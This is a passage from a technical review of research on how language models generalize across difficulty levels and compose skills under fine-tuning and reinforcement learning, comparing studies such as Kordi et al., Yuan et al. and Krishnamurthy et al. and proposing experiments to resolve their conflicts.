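Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They did not use human judgments of difficulty, such as school grade or number of steps. Instead, they collected the answers of thousands of language models from a public leaderboard, between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six datasets, and rated every question with a formula from educational testing:

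P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 88% when ability is two units above difficulty and falls to 12% when it is two units below. A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit the record of right and wrong answers. A question gets a high difficulty rating if even the stronger models tend to miss it.

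Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset by this rating and divided it into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Scores improved most in neighbouring bins and less in more distant ones, where they sometimes fell below the zero-shot score. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest bin improved on nearby bins but got worse on those from about the middle of the difficulty range upwards. Training on the hardest bins did not reliably help with easy questions either.

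Their ratings had little to do with human measures of difficulty. The number of steps correlated with the rating at 0.49 for GSM8K but −0.08 for MATH, a set of competition problems. In MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for models. Some of the difference comes from how models work. Counting, for example, is easy for people but can be hard for models.

Pretraining coverage is probably another reason. A college-level fact that appears on thousands of web pages may be easy for a model, while a simple question about something rarely written down may be hard. The formula cannot separate difficulty from coverage, because β depends only on how many models fail and how able they are. If most models' training data lack a topic, its questions get a high rating even if they would be easy to learn. A wrong answer key would also raise the rating. β is therefore useful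 for predicting which questions a model will miss, but telling difficulty from coverage also requires a measure that does not depend on models' answers, such as the number of steps.

Kordi and colleagues attribute the conflict with Hase and colleagues' results mainly to these ratings and to their own finer bins, which allow larger differences between training and test. The two studies also used different baselines. If a model scores 30% zero-shot and 31% after either easy or hard training, easy training has recovered 100% of the gap between zero-shot and hard training by Hase and colleagues' measure, but it has improved on zero-shot by only one point. The small bins may also have contributed, since one tenth of GSM8K's test set is about 132 questions and one tenth of MuSR is about 76. The models trained on these questions five times, which may have taught them more about those questions than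 about the task.

### When failure after training reflects the training

Wang, Nichani and colleagues showed that hard examples may not be enough without easier ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves a similar result for reinforcement learning. In its task, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains in scrambled order and names a starting point. The model must follow the links from that point to the end of its chain, and training rewards only the final answer. A problem is simple if the starting point is close to the end.

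If a fixed share c of the training problems are simple, a one-layer transformer learns to take each step correctly with probability at least 1 − ε, in a time that grows no faster than n²/(cε²), where n is the length of the chains. If every problem requires a number of steps proportional to n, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. On a long chain, an untrained model nearly always jumps somewhere it shouldn't and is then equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward gives almost no information about which steps were good.

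The proof assumes a simplified network that starts with a slight preference for following links forwards. An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained model, gave a similar result. The task was to find the value of a variable from a set of equations, and the test used only problems of difficulty 15:

| Difficulty of the reinforcement learning problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
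|---|---:|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Performance levelled off at 52.9% with training on only the hardest problems, so more of the same training would probably not have helped. A tester who tried only that could easily have mistaken this score for the model's limit. Training on only very simple problems also failed.

The order of the examples seems to matter much less than which difficulty levels they cover. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained six models on arithmetic word problems and on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They tried several curricula, including easy to hard and hard to easy, and none was consistently better than random order with the same number of training updates. This fits the theory by Wang, Nichani and colleagues, in which a mixture of levels works without sorting.

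The same study contains a clear case of a zero-shot failure that was not a model limit. In one type of word problem, the model has to combine several quantities, and the number of quantities sets the difficulty. Reinforcement learning covered 2 to 10 quantities. The table shows the results for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2:

| Quantities | In training? | Zero-shot | Trained in random order | Trained from easy to hard |
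|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | Yes | 4% | 94% | 94% |
| 11 | No | 2% | 93% | 88% |
| 13 | No | 0% | 85% | 84% |
| 15 | No | 1% | 69% | 69% |
| 16 or more | No | 0% | 53% | 52% |

The model learned the difficulty levels it was trained on and extrapolated well beyond them, although its accuracy still fell as problems got harder. On two of the three tasks, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions sometimes left models scoring lower at the harder levels than they had zero-shot, while reinforcement learning generally raised accuracy if the model could already solve some problems. Mordig and colleagues suggest that the supervised models had memorised the structure of the training problems.

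Even with suitable levels, the worked solutions may teach an unsuitable method. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used arithmetic modulo 11, with invented symbols for the numbers so that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could not rely on familiar sums. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by undoing the operations in reverse order. All models were first trained on solutions with two to five steps, then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps.

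A model that had seen only solutions that work forwards scored 11% on problems that ask for the starting number, before and after reinforcement learning. Guessing among 11 symbols would give about 9%. A model that had seen both methods improved from 27% to 94% with reinforcement learning, because it learned which method suited which problem. The first model therefore scored low because of the method in its fine-tuning data, not because of a general inability to solve such problems.

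### Training separate skills

Adding examples of each skill is often easier than adding examples of their combinations. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained on separate skills with reinforcement learning can then combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills, then tested them on problems that required two of the skills together. Accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%, but the gains almost never carried over to the combined problems. The exceptions involved conceptually close skills that the model had practised enough during joint training.

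Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that such training gives a model no reason to learn composition. They created 25 functions that change strings, for example by removing vowels or repeating each letter, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama 3.1 8B first learned what each function does through fine-tuning on single functions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on either single functions or pairs, without showing it the definitions. The test combined functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning.

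After training on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems, less than 25% of those with two functions, and almost none with three. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 81% of the two-function problems. After training on two-function problems, its accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on three functions and from 1% to 15% on four. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the same two-function problems never raised accuracy on three functions above 2.6%.

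Yuan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the mistakes on three-function problems. Before training on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the composition, for example by applying only one function. After the training, none did, and most mistakes were errors in a single function. The string training also helped on Countdown, a task that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, but only in a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown. That model's accuracy with three numbers was 35%, compared with 17% without the string training.

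These results are good evidence that practice on pairs changed how the model approached longer problems. They are weaker evidence that composition was a new skill. The earlier fine-tuning used about 116,000 solutions to single-function problems, which may have trained the model to apply one function and ignore the rest. A tester could check this by giving the original Llama the function definitions in the prompt and seeing whether it can already apply two or three functions in turn.

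In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared separate and composed training more broadly, using operations on data structures. A separate problem might ask for one insertion into a list, and a composed problem for a series of insertions and deletions. They trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on problems up to length 30.

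| Type of composition | After training on separate steps | After training on composed problems |
|---|---|---|
| One operation, repeated | Slight gain | Clear gain |
| Different operations in sequence | Little or no gain | Clear gain |
| Branches that the model must later merge | Little gain, soon near zero as problems grow | Much better, but also falls sharply with length |

Training on composed problems also kept or improved accuracy on the separate steps. Each composed problem contains several operations, so it may give more practice. But in the task with branches, a lack of practice at the separate steps cannot explain the models' failure, because all of them were already near-perfect on those steps.

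He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound. Let ε be the model's error rate on the separate training problems, and let C compare how often each situation arises in a composed problem with its share of the separate training. Then

P(failure on the composed problem) ≤ C · ε

C is the largest such ratio. If a ten-step problem contains the same mix of situations as the separate training, C is 10, and a 1% error rate in that training means at most 10% of composed problems fail. If some situation arises twice per composed problem but makes up only 1% of the separate training, C is at least 200, and the same error rate guarantees nothing. Merging branches can also create situations that never occur in separate training, so even perfect accuracy in that training would not guarantee success on composed problems.

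For the chain of modular additions, uniform practice on all 49 single additions gives the smallest possible C. If the model gets 0.1% of single additions wrong, at most 0.8% of chains of eight additions should fail. This holds only if the model handles an addition the same way inside a chain as on its own. Yuan and colleagues' model did not do this with its functions.

### When composed training fails

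Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that even reinforcement learning on composed problems can fail. They joined several of their modulo-11 problems so that the answer to one part appeared in the next, and trained on problems with three to five parts. Accuracy on these problems rose substantially if the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part problems, but did not improve at all if it had included only single problems, even though the model could solve the parts. They say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results.

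In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) also attribute the ability to compose steps to supervised fine-tuning, here on writing short programs. A handful of examples was enough if no shortcut could replace the full combination of steps, but ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. In their experiments, reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

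Other studies did find such extension. *Composition-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on ordinary problems joined in pairs, then tested them on problems with three parts. Average accuracy was 69% for a four-billion-parameter model and 78% for one with 30 billion, compared with 40% and 58% after training on the original problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers and new forms of expression. However, the models continued to struggle with expressions such as 3 + (4 × (5 − 2)), in which most of the work is on the right. The number of steps alone therefore does not determine which combinations a model will learn.

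The studies disagree less once one separates the problems they trained on:

| Study | Composed problems before reinforcement learning | Problems in reinforcement learning | Result on composed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None in fine-tuning | Single functions | Near zero with three functions |
| Yuan and colleagues | None in fine-tuning | Two functions | Gains with three and four functions |
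| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None in fine-tuning | Three to five parts | No gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two parts, in fine-tuning | Three to five parts | Substantial gain |
| He and colleagues | No added fine-tuning | Separate steps | Little gain |
| He and colleagues | No added fine-tuning | Composed problems | Clear gain |

Training on separate skills alone did little in any of these experiments, and the results in *OMEGA* are consistent with this. Training on composed tasks without earlier composed examples worked for Yuan and for He but not for Krishnamurthy, which is the remaining conflict.

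### Does earlier exposure explain the conflict?

Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, so reinforcement learning may only have strengthened patterns that pretraining already supported. The string functions were new to Llama, but the problems were written in Python with one function call inside another, and Llama's training data surely included a great deal of such code.

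Exposure could also explain why Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model did not improve, but only if it had seen less composition than the other model, which nobody has measured. Qwen2.5 was also pretrained on code and mathematics, and questions whose second part uses the answer to the first are common in textbooks. The two models also differed in size, at 1.5 billion and eight billion parameters.

The difficulty of the reinforcement learning problems is at least as plausible an explanation. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, the easiest combinations, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues went directly from single problems to combinations of three or more. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that reinforcement learning extended what a model could do only when the training problems were just beyond its existing ability. Training on long problems from the start worked for He and colleagues, but their models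 had probably seen many list operations in code and could already solve some of the problems.

Lucky answers may have made the difference larger. In arithmetic modulo 11, a model that takes the wrong steps still ends on the right symbol about 9% of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used eight attempts per problem, so such a model would get at least one lucky success on about 53% of problems, and training would reward the wrong steps that led to it. In the string task, an answer is almost impossible to guess, so a reward nearly always follows correct steps.

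The string-rewriting experiment, in which Abdulsalam and colleagues controlled the pretraining data, gives some direct evidence that exposure matters. Steps that shorten a string were equally common in two versions of the data, but in one version they followed each other less often. After pretraining on that version, reinforcement learning did not produce shortcuts that combine several steps into one, as it did after pretraining on the other. But all versions contained chains of steps, so the experiment does not show what happens after pretraining on isolated steps only.

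They also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits one step at a time, then trained it with reinforcement learning. They tested it on four levels of problems that were too long to solve one step at a time within the length limit. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each level. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The shortcuts it used after reinforcement learning had not appeared in fine-tuning, but Qwen's pretraining data are unknown, so their objection to Yuan and colleagues applies here too.

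A test that takes little compute would swap the two designs. It would repeat the modulo-11 experiment without composed fine-tuning, starting reinforcement learning with two-part problems, and repeat the string experiment with only three to five functions. If the first model now improves and the second does not, the level of the training problems explains the conflict, and we need not assume different exposure.

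Testing whether exposure itself matters requires control over pretraining. A researcher could pretrain two identical small models on the same single operations, include two-part problems for only one of them, and then train both on two-part problems with the same reinforcement learning. The task should have too many possible answers for lucky guesses, and a program should check every step. Both models should also solve two-part problems equally often before reinforcement learning starts, which the researcher could arrange by, for example, giving the unexposed model easier operations. If only the exposed model then learns to solve longer problems, exposure contributes something beyond more frequent early success. If both learn equally well, exposure matters mainly because it gives reinforcement learning some correct solutions to reward.
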